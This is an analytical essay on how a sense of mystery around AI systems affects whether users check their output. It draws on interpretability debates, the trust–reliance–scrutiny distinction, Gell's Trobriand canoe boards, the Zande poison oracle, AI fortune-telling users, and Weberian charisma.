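# How perceived mystery around AI systems affects users' willingness to scrutinize them

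## What counts as mystery in an AI system, and what counts as scrutiny?

Perceived mystery, or mystique, is a user's sense that an AI system has powers that ordinary explanation or calculation could not account for. Many people experience AI in roughly this way. A program drafts a contract or identifies a rash from a photograph, and neither the user nor the company selling it can explain exactly how. Scrutiny means testing a system or its output, such as by checking a source, working the problem independently, asking for reasons or contesting a decision.

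A sense of mystery could increase or reduce scrutiny. People might defer to a system they find uncanny, or they might distrust it and check it more closely. Mystery might also make no difference, because people skip checking for more ordinary reasons, such as being in a hurry. Deciding between these possibilities requires distinguishing whether a person likes AI, whether they act on its output, and whether they check that output.

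### Opacity is a fact, mystery is an impression

A system is opaque when its workings are hidden or hard to follow, whether or not anyone finds this mysterious. In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a lender hides its credit-scoring formula from competitors and from applicants who might game it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read a company's code even if the company publishes it. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) quotes Burrell's description of a "mismatch" between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

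Burrell's distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A court can order a secretive firm to disclose its formula, and a person who cannot read code can take a course or hire someone who can. Neither remedy works when the obstacle is scale, because even a trained specialist who has the complete file of numbers that makes up a large neural network will struggle to say why it gave one answer over another.

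A system's opacity does not determine whether its users find it mysterious. Most people have no idea how their bank computes a credit score, yet few think the bank has special powers. People can also be astonished by a short program that any competent programmer could easily explain. Opacity can make a system seem more mysterious, but researchers who want to know whether users see it that way have to ask or observe them, because inspecting the system is not enough.

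### What developers could explain in 2026

AI companies have themselves reported large gaps in their understanding of their models. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described looking inside a model and seeing "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow performed cognitive tasks. That December, Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, how models acquire abilities and behave is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

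A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that each respond to some inputs and ignore others. Many specialists had given up on reading networks directly because early studies found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs at once. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed this reasoning in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activity) had one main job. Another 7% or so had two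 related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

Two technical papers supported parts of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see what each contributed. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

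Other specialists were unpersuaded. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, 2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs, for each word or word-piece it processes, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so there is more to read in the bigger models.

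In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) take up an older worry about interpretability tools, warning that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a faulty analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

The percentages from Cammarata and Hilton probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Knowing what most neurons respond to is a real advance, but it falls well short of explaining why a model recommended a particular drug to a particular patient, because that depends on many neurons acting together. Opacity of scale therefore remained in late 2026, and specialists disagreed about how quickly it was shrinking.

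### Weber's streetcar

People have long lived with machines they cannot explain. In his 1917 Munich lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber argued that people in a scientific age hardly know more about the conditions of their own lives than people in societies without modern science. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car gets moving and doesn't need to know; the passenger just counts on it and plans accordingly. People who live by simple tools, Weber said, know their tools far better. He was also willing to bet that the economists in the hall would disagree about how money comes to buy things.

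Weber distinguishes modern people by their belief that they could find out how the streetcar works if they wished to, and hence that "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". They see no need to placate spirits. Weber calls this condition disenchantment. People can be disenchanted without knowing how things work, as long as they think they could learn.

A neural network is an awkward case for the theory. It consists entirely of calculation, so it should be the least magical of objects, but the passenger trusts the car because an engineer somewhere can explain it. Campolo and Crawford draw on the political theorist Jane Bennett to argue that in a disenchanted world experts can ultimately explain things, even where ordinary people cannot. With deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), even the engineers can explain only part of how a system works. Campolo and Crawford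 observe that specialists have responded by talking of alchemy and magic, and they use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents AI as both beyond explanation and reliably accurate.

A defender of Weber can answer that he only claimed calculation could master everything "in principle". Every step a network takes is arithmetic, and an explanation that nobody has yet found is different from one that nobody could find. A disenchanted person would have expected the 2026 work on neurons. Campolo and Crawford find this argument in remarks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the success of deep learning "still a kind of magic" but said that theoretical understanding was beginning to arrive. They reply "Perhaps", then observe that talk of enchantment already shapes how people see these systems. Both sides seem partly right. Deep learning does not refute Weber on what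 calculation can eventually master, but it weakens the everyday assumption that somebody already knows how these systems work.

Streetcar passengers rely every day on a machine they neither understand nor check, yet they don't find it mysterious. Similarly, a person who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it may be in awe of the chatbot, or may simply be treating it like a streetcar. Researchers who record only unchecked answers cannot tell which explanation applies.

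Routine confidence in a machine is reasonable when its failures are obvious, as when a streetcar breaks down in the road. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, language models can state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as fact, which makes the errors hard to detect. Routine confidence in them is therefore much less reasonable.

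### The perceived mystique model

In *Perceived Mystique In Generative AI*, a short paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, Seibel and Maier (2026) propose a concept of mystery that researchers could measure. They define perceived mystique as the attribution of "transcendent, more than algorithmic agency" to generative AI. They want to explain why, when the stakes are high, some users rely on AI output they cannot verify while others refuse to use AI at all.

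In their model, certain social and technical cues lead a user to see mystique in the system, which then evokes either awe or a sense of threat. The model predicts that users who feel awe will overrely on the system, meaning they will act on wrong output when checking could have revealed the error. It predicts that users who feel threatened will avoid the system. The abstract reports no results, so both paths are hypotheses, as is the claim that mystique differs from neighbouring concepts.

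The model could help explain contradictory findings. If half the users in an experiment feel awe and half feel threatened, the effects on their behaviour could cancel out, and a researcher looking only at the average would wrongly conclude that mystery has no effect. Measuring the two emotions separately would reveal the opposing effects.

The scheme also has a gap, because neither path ends in checking. A person who avoids AI out of fear has no output to test, and so scrutinizes it no more than someone who accepts everything. The scheme has no obvious place for someone who finds a system uncanny and therefore examines its answers closely, whether out of suspicion or curiosity.

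The definitions also raise problems. A user who sees a program as an oracle, inexplicably accurate but with no will of its own, perceives mystery in the ordinary sense. That user might still score low on a scale built around agency, which means treating the program as something that acts. Overreliance is also hard to demonstrate in the situations that interest Seibel and Maier most, because if an output truly cannot be verified, nobody can establish that checking would have exposed an error.

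### Trust, reliance, receptivity and scrutiny

Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had invented. This example is useful for separating four terms.

AI receptivity is willingness to use AI or to have it used. The lawyers showed some receptivity just by opening the program. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), who study consumers, connect receptivity with seeing AI as magical. This connection doesn't establish what people do with the answers they get, since a keen user may verify every line.

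Trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of how another will act. The lawyers may have felt a great deal of trust, or they may have had misgivings but faced a deadline.

Reliance means acting on a system's output. The lawyers relied on the model when they filed the brief, whatever they felt about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, which is one reason trust and reliance do not always rise and fall together.

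Scrutiny consists of acts an observer could record, such as opening a cited source, writing down one's own answer before seeing the AI's, rerunning a calculation, or filing an appeal. A user's report of having been careful is weaker evidence, and so is rejecting the AI's answer. A doctor who accepts a suggestion after checking it against the patient's records has scrutinised it, but dismissing every suggestion unread involves no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave call the opposite extreme cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

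Overreliance can be defined by the outcome or by how well the user checked. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a common definition of the first kind, in which a user overrelies by adopting a wrong output. When they classify real incidents from a public database, however, they look for reliance on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The lawyers overrelied in both senses, while someone who never checks but happens to get correct answers overrelies only in the second.

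### Three users, one hundred questions

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its users can accept or reject each answer, and a user who rejects an answer and works alone is right 60% of the time. Three users handle the same 100 answers differently.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Correct after rejecting | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
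| User A | 78 | 18 | 4 | 2.4 | 80.4 |
| User B | 60 | 6 | 34 | 20.4 | 80.4 |
| User C | 80 | 6 | 14 | 8.4 | 88.4 |

User A trusts broadly and accepts 96 answers, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. User B doubts broadly and catches 14 of the wrong answers, but also rejects 20 right ones. A and B get the same score. User C catches the same 14 errors as B without rejecting any right answers, and scores eight points higher than both.

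If a user accepts R right answers and W wrong ones, the expected total is R + 0.6 × (100 − R − W), which simplifies to 60 + 0.4R − 0.6W. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore adds 0.6 of a point on average, and rejecting a right one loses 0.4, so rejecting answers raises the expected total only if more than 40% of them are wrong. Of the 34 answers B rejected, 14 (41%) were wrong, which put B's expected total less than half a point above the 80 that comes from accepting everything. If B had rejected 34 answers at random, the expected total would have dropped to 73.2.

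Someone comparing only acceptance rates would place C, at 86%, between A and B and miss that C is far better at telling good answers from bad. Raees and Papangelis point out more generally that users of an accurate system can score well by accepting all its suggestions, but that this is only compliance. Appropriate reliance requires users to distinguish correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

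The example favors doubters by assuming that users do equally well on every question. The questions an AI gets wrong may well be hard for people too. If users were right only 30% of the time on those questions, A would finish with 79.8, B with 76.2 and C with 84.2. Broad doubt would then do worse than broad trust, and selective checking would still do best. The totals also leave out the time that checking takes.

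Experimenters often measure these differences by asking for the user's own answer first, then showing the AI's answer and letting the user switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases where only one of the two is right. If the user is right at first, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching to the AI's is overreliance. If the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design of this kind.

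This design shows whether advice moved people in the right direction. It has a blind spot when the user and the AI both start out wrong, because switching between their answers can't produce the right one, although checking the source might have. It also requires everyone to work on the problem alone before seeing the AI's answer. That is itself an act of scrutiny, and users outside the laboratory can skip it. Users can also change their answers after ten minutes with a reference book or without any thought, so a researcher who wants to know which happened has to record what they did in between.

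## Why do people defer to techniques they cannot explain?

Long before chatbots existed, anthropologists were studying how people treat techniques they cannot explain. Two of their cases come up repeatedly in writing about AI: a carved canoe from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, and a poison oracle from central Africa. The canoe case suggests that an impressive technique can weaken people's judgement, while the oracle case suggests that people can test a technique constantly and still never doubt it.

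### Gell and the canoe prow-board

Men on the islands east of mainland Papua New Guinea take part in the Kula, a ceremonial exchange in which they sail to neighbouring islands to trade shell necklaces for arm-shells. A man who attracts many coveted valuables becomes famous throughout the ring of islands, so he wants his overseas partners to part with their best pieces. Trobriand Islanders mount a brightly coloured board, carved with spirals, at the prow of a Kula canoe, and the partners see it from the shore as the fleet comes in. According to Alfred Gell, in *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), the board is meant to make these partners "take leave of their senses" and hand over more than they otherwise would.

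Gell considers a biological explanation for how a pattern could do that, but he knows of no evidence that the boards work by disturbing anyone's vision. The board's bold circles resemble the eye-spots on a butterfly's wing, which put off attacking birds, and its opposed spirals pull the eye in two directions at once. Gell accepts that people respond to such features, but he considers the response mild.

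Gell's own answer is that the viewer takes the slight dazzle as a sign of magic. Carving the root of an ironwood tree so smoothly is very hard with the few tools available, and Trobrianders believe that a carver manages it through magic acquired at his initiation. They therefore take an impressive board as a sign that the canoe's owner has magical prowess and can call on a carver who has it too. Gell argues that a plastic cast of the same board would lose its potency even if it looked identical, because the potency depends on how the viewer thinks the object was made.

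Enchantment, on Gell's account, requires some knowledge and is strongest in people who know the materials but cannot see how to get from them to the result. Gell recalls visiting Salisbury Cathedral at about the age of eleven. He forgot the building but vividly remembered a two-foot-high matchstick model of it. He had worked with matches and glue himself, so he understood the task, but he could not imagine the skill and patience needed to finish it. He put his penny in the collecting box even though he had no interest in the upkeep of cathedrals. Similarly, someone who has struggled to write a sonnet may be more impressed by a chatbot's sonnet than someone who has never tried.

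Viewers who cannot explain how a work was made have to credit somebody with the power they lack. Often this is the maker, but Gell argues that it can also be whoever commands the maker. People who could not work out how Bernini carved his marble bust of Louis XIV were readier to believe in the king's equally obscure powers. In medieval churches, where the sculptors and glassmakers stayed anonymous, the authority went entirely to the Church. Thomas and Veldhuis apply Gell's argument to AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence Magic?*, since AI engineers also combine technical skill with some artistry. By the same reasoning, an impressive chatbot should raise the standing of the company that owns it.

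Gell distinguishes a technical miracle, which viewers attribute to a human being with powers beyond their own, from a process that is only mysterious. Crowds admire a nineteenth-century painting of a letter rack because it looks as real as a photograph, but nobody would pay even a small sum for an actual photograph of one. Most people can't explain photography either, but they think of it as an uncanny natural process, like a caterpillar turning into a butterfly, and regard the photographer as a button-presser. A person who types a request and receives a picture looks a lot like a button-presser too. If users think AI output just emerges from a machine, Gell's theory gives little reason to expect awe or deference. The theory applies better where users imagine brilliant engineers behind the system or treat the program as a kind of artist. Seibel and Maier's definition of mystique similarly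 requires users to see agency in the system.

The theory is also weaker evidence about scrutiny than it first appears. A dazzled partner who bargains badly comes close to failing to check, but Gell gives no figures for what partners handed over, with or without an impressive board. He observes that islanders attribute a partner's generosity to magic, which leaves open whether the board caused any of it.

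Gell also deliberately ignored whether works of art are any good. He called this "methodological philistinism" and compared it to the way sociologists of religion set aside whether religious beliefs are true. This works well enough for canoe-boards, but with AI, the accuracy of the output separates sensible reliance from overreliance. An account that ignores accuracy can describe deference but cannot show that it is a mistake. An experimenter could, however, test Gell's claim about plastic boards by showing people identical AI answers with different stories about how the system produced them, and recording who checks them.

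Gell's essay makes a second argument, which has little to do with awe and may matter more for everyday use of AI. Gell describes magic as an ideal technology that gives the same product without any work. Trobriand gardeners labour over their yams, while the garden magician's spells describe a garden that grows without obstacles. Real canoes likewise look slow beside the flying canoe of myth. People judge actual techniques by how close they come to this ideal. Checking is work, so users who value a chatbot for producing things with almost no effort have a reason to skip checking, whether or not the chatbot seems mysterious. Gell adds in a note that modern "costless" production usually shifts the burden to someone else, and an unchecked AI document similarly leaves the checking to whoever receives it. Applying Gell's argument to AI is an inference, but it gives a more direct reason to expect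 less scrutiny than his account of the prow-board does.

### The Zande poison oracle

The Azande live where South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic meet. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork among them in the late 1920s and published his account in 1937 (published in Brazil as *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*, 2005). At the time of his fieldwork, the Azande blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, but Evans-Pritchard noted that they made exceptions for clear cases of incompetence or a broken taboo. Once they suspected witchcraft, they needed to know who was responsible, and the poison oracle, *benge*, was the most authoritative way to find out.

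The poison was a red powder from a forest creeper that acted like strychnine. Mixed with water, it killed some fowls and left others unharmed. Evans-Pritchard's photographs in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* show an operator sitting on the ground, holding a bird's beak open and pouring the liquid in. The questioner sat nearby and spoke to the poison. People held consultations away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, to keep them secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. In another picture at the museum, the operator is a boy, which suggests that, unlike with Gell's carver, authority came from the poison and not from the skill of the person handling it.

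The questioner told the poison to kill the fowl if a certain man had committed adultery and to spare it if he was innocent. The questioner then checked the verdict on a second bird with the terms reversed, so if the first bird had died, the second had to live to confirm the verdict. If both birds died or both survived, the questioner had no valid answer.

The second test is a cleverer check than it may seem. Suppose the poison has no connection with guilt and kills 70% of birds regardless of the question. A guilty verdict requires the first bird to die and the second to survive, which happens in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of consultations. An innocent verdict requires the reverse, which also happens in 21%. The remaining 58% give no verdict. A strong batch of poison therefore does not make guilty verdicts more likely than innocent ones, and a batch that kills every bird cannot produce a guilty verdict.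 But a valid verdict is still equally likely to be guilty or innocent, whatever the truth, so the second test can detect bad poison but cannot show whether the oracle can detect adultery.

Gillies explains that people took the unpredictability of the bird's response as a guarantee of truth, much as we might suspect fraud in an experiment whose result someone could know beforehand. Checking for unpredictability is a sensible test for cheating, but it cannot distinguish a truthful oracle from a random one, because both are unpredictable.

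Appeals had the same limitation. After a death, relatives privately consulted a poison oracle to identify the witch. If the prince's oracle confirmed the name, the verdict was final and the witch owed compensation. An accused person's best defence was to ask for his own consultation. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a comparison of divination in two other African societies, adds that the last appeal was to the king's oracle, which was of the same kind as all the others and used the same technique. If these oracles were random, a higher one would have confirmed about half of the earlier valid verdicts, and each confirmation would have looked like evidence.

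The Azande knew that their poison oracle sometimes failed. Evans-Pritchard recorded that they blamed failures on gathering the wrong plant, breaking a taboo, old poison, witchcraft or an angry ghost. A man who distrusted his poison might test it with a question whose answer he knew, telling it to kill the fowl if he was going to spear the moon that day. If the bird died, he concluded that his batch was bad, without doubting that poison in general could answer questions. Because witchcraft was an accepted reason for failure, a wrong answer could even strengthen the beliefs that made the oracle necessary.

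### Scrutinizing a verdict and scrutinizing a practice

The Azande scrutinized their oracle by repeating tests, rejecting bad poison and appealing verdicts. But they were checking a particular verdict or batch, not how often poison oracles in general are right. To find that out, they would have had to collect many verdicts, including the embarrassing ones, and compare them with facts they had learned in some other way. The secrecy of consultations would have made this difficult. The colonial government's courts refused oracle evidence without testing the practice, because officials considered it absurd.

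AI users can easily end up in a similar position. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer might ask whether it is sure, or put the question to a second chatbot that learned from much the same text. Agreement between the two is some evidence, since these systems, unlike the fowls, are often right. But if both learned the same error, the second answer will seem to confirm the first. A user who does catch a mistake can blame a badly worded question or an outdated version of the program, and these explanations are hard to resist because they are often correct. To tell whether mistakes are rare or common, someone has to count them over many questions, which individual users can seldom do.

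If users treat AI systems as the Azande treated their oracles, they may check them often rather than less, but in ways that can never count against the system as a whole. An experiment that recorded only the number of checks would miss this. Evans-Pritchard's evidence for the pattern among the Azande is good, because he watched consultations over a long period, but extending it to AI rests on analogy.

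Anthropologists have compared AI to divination. Thomas and Veldhuis liken feeding crime statistics to a program that tells police whom to target to feeding poison to a chicken. In both cases, people provide an input and receive guidance on a question of justice through an obscure process. In *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, Cearns (2026) argues that AI and divination both turn uncertainty into provisional certainty and depend on specialist interpreters and trust in opaque processes. Her example is a British local authority that used machine learning to predict which children were at risk, drawing on data such as their parents' mental health and finances.

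The same example shows the limits of the comparison. Cearns reports that people still disputed how well the software could predict and how far it should guide or replace social workers' decisions. They were questioning the whole practice, which Azande rarely did with *benge*, and they had better means of doing so. Predictions about children are hard to verify, partly because intervention changes what happens, but a researcher can at least compare them with later records. Cearns also writes that people are often inclined to believe a language model that sounds authoritative, even without knowing how it arrived at its answer. This may well be true, but she offers it as an observation and does not measure how often people then check the answer.

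### Belief alongside doubt

People can be sceptical of individual practitioners and still believe in the practice. Evans-Pritchard found that many Azande thought particular witch-doctors were frauds but were sure that genuine ones existed. This doubt did not damage the institution and may have protected it, because people could dismiss each exposed cheat as one of the fakes.

Thomas, Nafus and Sherman (2018) describe a similar mixture of faith and doubt in *Algorithms as Fetish*, which draws mainly on ethnographic research in 2016 with professionals in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They borrow an idea from the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that a fetish, an object to which people attribute power, need not be a sign of confused thinking. People can know that they made the object and still give it real force by agreeing to act as if it had power, as they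 do with a contract. On this view, an engineer can know an algorithm's flaws in detail and still talk about what it will achieve, because investment and jobs depend on shared faith in it. Thomas, Nafus and Sherman worry about a later stage, when people stop treating such objects as provisional and start treating them as gods or demons. Their argument makes it risky to infer behaviour from professed belief, since a professional who speaks of an algorithm with great confidence may also test it every day.

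*The magic of AI* (2026), the introduction to a September issue of *Anthropological Theory*, argues that AI's apparent autonomy is less a property of the technology than "a collectively sustained form of belief". This belief makes AI seem inevitable, attracts political and economic investment, and hides the human labour and infrastructure that the systems depend on. If that is right, mystery would mainly lead citizens to ask fewer questions about who builds AI and who profits from it, though they might still check the facts a chatbot gave them.

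The argument is convincing about inevitability, which depends partly on what people believe and fund. It is less convincing about autonomy, because engineers can test whether a program can carry out a long task without anyone directing it, and the result does not depend on collective belief. The introduction proposes a framework, which other articles in the issue develop through ethnography, so its claims about trust and opacity are interpretations that an observer could apply to very different behaviour.

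According to Thomas and Veldhuis, M. C. Elish and danah boyd object that loosely equating AI with magic plays down the labour, knowledge and physical resources that go into it. *The magic of AI* uses the same vocabulary to expose that labour. Both positions can be right, because analysing a belief in magic as an anthropologist is different from encouraging it in an advertisement.

The journal article *Very small and a bit flat?* (2026) treats generative AI as both "miracle and magic trick". One of its two perspectives concerns belief in AI's seemingly miraculous ability to reproduce human knowledge, intelligence and creativity. The pairing is useful because miracles and tricks can cause equal astonishment but invite different behaviour, so amazement alone does not determine whether people look for an explanation. People at a magic show, for example, know that there is a method, and some try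 to spot it.

### Magic as exacting work

In *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, Malefyt and Artz (2026) argue that instructing a language model well takes the same discipline as performing a magical rite, which requires the right words in the right order and setting. For a language model, this means clear and specific language, a framing that supplies context, and a structured sequence of steps. They reject the picture of AI as a "dark magic" that beguiles its users. In their view, skilled users form a relationship with the model in which human expertise and the machine's pattern recognition shape each other.

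Treating magic as compatible with technical skill has good precedent in anthropology. Cearns retells an example from Gell's other work about salt-makers in the New Guinea highlands in the late nineteenth century. They recited magic formulae at different stages of a competent technical process: burning aquatic plants, filtering the ashes with water and evaporating the brine.

If Malefyt and Artz are right, a sense of magic could make users more careful. But the care they describe goes mainly into the request. A user can spend twenty minutes writing a prompt and then paste the answer into a report unread. Users who see prompting as a ritual can also blame a chatbot's failure on their own wording, as a magician might blame a failed spell on mispronunciation. This resembles the Zande explanation about old poison, and it could lead people to keep refining their questions when they should be asking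 whether the system can do the task.

Their evidence is a set of case studies from the *AI Anthropology Toolkit*, software that Artz created. The cases can show that careful prompting is possible and that skilled practitioners find it productive, but not that thinking of prompting as magic leads anyone to check more. Showing that would require a comparison with people who write equally careful prompts but think of them as ordinary instructions.

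### Fortune-telling without the mystique

People who consult AI about their fate might seem the most likely to find it mysterious. In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in China, aged 18 to 52, who had used generative AI for divination. They also collected 1,842 posts and comments over three weeks in March 2025 from WeChat, the social platform RedNote and the forums of Cece, a fortune-telling app. The interviewees had asked general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, as well as specialist apps, for tarot readings, horoscopes, face readings and BaZi, a Chinese system that reads a person's destiny from their time of birth.

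These users valued AI because it was quick and cheap, and they could consult it at home without an appointment. Several found its readings standardised and missed the mystique of a human diviner. One said that AI "lacks the depth of a real human fortune-teller". Ling and colleagues cite earlier work in which an algorithm's opacity becomes part of its mystical allure, but their own interviewees often found AI rather flat, not mysterious, even though they could not see how it worked.

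How seriously people took the readings depended largely on why they wanted them. Some were playing, or let the app choose a lucky food for the day. Those who came to compare AI with traditional divination were the most critical. People facing major decisions were usually cautious, while those seeking comfort were more receptive and often asked again, adjusting the question slightly each time. A 52-year-old business owner said that when a result was unsatisfactory, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it."

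Asking again works very differently here than in the Zande second test, though the two look similar. The Zande questioner announced in advance which result would confirm the verdict and could end up with no verdict at all, whereas the business owner stops when he gets an answer he likes. If 40% of readings are favourable and readings are independent, someone willing to ask five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one good fortune (1 − 0.6⁵). An observer who counted repeated questions as scrutiny would therefore mistake this man for one of the most careful users in the study.

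One participant said people shouldn't rely on AI for big decisions, but also described returning to it to "reconfirm" high-stakes decisions when doubts arose. The two statements are compatible if the AI serves only to reassure the participant after the choice, but they show how little people's stated attitudes reveal about their use of AI. Online communities added to the reassurance, as people shared their readings and reinforced one another's interpretations.

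The sample is small and skews young, only six interviewees used these tools every week, and Ling and colleagues recruited only people who had already tried AI divination. They did not measure perceived mystery and compare it with checking. Still, the interviews count against a simple theory that mystery stops people from checking, since some users sensed little mystery and asked only for an answer they liked. The interviews fit better with the idea that mystique lends authority, because users who found AI lacking in mystique tended to rank it below a human diviner, though they did not start verifying its predictions. A tarot reading offers very little to verify, and a user who dislikes one can do little except ignore it or draw another card.

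## Can a machine hold charismatic authority?

Some of the AI fortune-teller users whom Ling and colleagues interviewed still gave human diviners an authority that they did not give the software. Max Weber called this personal kind of authority charismatic authority, in which people obey someone because they believe that person has exceptional powers.

Weber contrasted charismatic authority with traditional and legal-rational authority. Traditional authority rests on custom, as when villagers obey a hereditary chief because their parents obeyed his father. Legal-rational authority rests on rules and belongs to an office. A driver pays a fine because the law entitles the officer to impose it, whatever she thinks of the officer. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in a particular person, as when people leave their farms to follow a prophet though neither custom nor law requires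 it.

People can defer to AI under any of these types of authority, and real cases mix them. A benefits clerk who follows a software score because the office manual requires it is under legal-rational authority. She may never check the score and still think the software is stupid, since her employer's rule is enough to explain why she follows it.

For Weber, charisma depends on what followers believe, so a machine could have it without any special powers. A stronger objection is that Weber had in mind people who demand obedience. A prophet announces a mission and believes others have a duty to follow him, whereas a chatbot normally waits for instructions. This difference may not matter much, since the Zande questioner also gave the poison oracle instructions and still felt bound by its verdict.

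### Proof and routine

Weber thought that charismatic leaders had to keep proving themselves. A prophet has to work miracles, a warlord has to win, and above all their followers have to benefit. If a leader keeps failing for long enough, the followers leave. One of Weber's examples was the Chinese emperor, who ruled as the Son of Heaven. After a flood, a drought or a defeat in war, the emperor did public penance, and if the disasters went on he could lose his throne.

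Charisma is also hard to sustain over time, because followers have to earn a living and leaders die. Weber described how a movement then settles into routine. Its members may search for a successor who shows the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists search for a new Dalai Lama, or they may accept the leader's child, or attach the special power to an office. A Catholic priest can celebrate a valid Mass even if he is dull or sinful, because his power comes from his ordination. Followers can therefore keep obeying after they stop asking for proof, just as parishioners don't ask their priest for miracles.

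Software can't easily hold an office whose authority comes from ordination, because a program can't earn that authority by giving good answers. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash.

Workplaces have no such barrier. Suppose a demonstration of an AI system awes a manager, who buys it for the whole department. Two years later, new employees use it because everybody does, much as Weber's passengers use the streetcar. A researcher who surveyed them would find little awe and might conclude that awe had nothing to do with their habits, although it was the reason the manager bought the system.

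### The laptop that stayed charismatic

Weber wrote mainly about people. Morgan Ames's *Charismatic Technology* (2015) applies his idea to an object, the XO laptop made by the One Laptop per Child project. The project, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab, aimed to transform education in poorer countries by giving children cheap, rugged computers that they could learn from by themselves. Ames followed it from 2008 to 2015, reading its mailing lists, interviewing developers and spending seven months with a project in Latin America.

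Ames argues that a charismatic object gets its power from what it promises to do, and distinguishes this from fetishism, a fixation on the object's material form. Ames also borrows the sociologist Donald McIntosh's idea that charisma is "not so much a quality as an experience", so the same laptop can be charismatic to an engineer and ordinary to a child.

The laptop fell well short of its promises. Its supporters called it the hundred-dollar laptop, but the price never fell below $188. The project planned to have hundreds of millions in use but sold about 2.5 million. Journalists loved the hand crank for charging it, but no working prototype ever had one. The laptops could connect directly to one another, but they stopped working when more than a few did so. Project leaders boasted that the machine was easy to repair, but it often broke in the schools, and the screen was the second most common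 part to break and the second most expensive to replace.

People remained enthusiastic about the project despite all this. Companies including Google and Red Hat gave millions of dollars and hundreds of hours of programmers' time between 2005 and 2008. Newspapers repeated stories, which Ames thinks were probably apocryphal, of children teaching their parents to read. People were still repeating these stories in 2015, despite ample evidence that the project had not lived up to its promises, and major art museums had added the laptop to their collections.

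Ames treats this persistence as part of charisma, while Weber expected charisma to fade when proof ran out. One way to reconcile them is to ask who saw the failures. In Henry Jenkins' *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), Ames said that almost none of the children cared about the project's vision, and that those who used the laptop at all pursued their own interests with it. The people devoted to it were developers, donors and journalists, most of whom never had to teach a class with it. Unlike the Chinese emperor's subjects, who could see for themselves that the harvest had failed, a programmer in California could not see a broken screen in a Latin American classroom. Ames also observes that funders of school technology tend to declare a project finished and move on before researchers start to report the gap between promises and results.

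If that is right, charisma should last longest among people shielded from the consequences. With AI, these might be executives who buy a system only their staff will use, or ordinary users when an error in an answer comes to light months later or never.

Ames's method has a weakness, though. Ames says the project's continued charm despite its failures shows that charisma is at play. But if we recognise charisma by lasting devotion, we cannot also use charisma to explain why the devotion lasted. Donors might have persisted because they had already spent so much, or because they cared about poor children and had no better idea. Ames chose one striking case and did not compare it with failed projects that people dropped at once.

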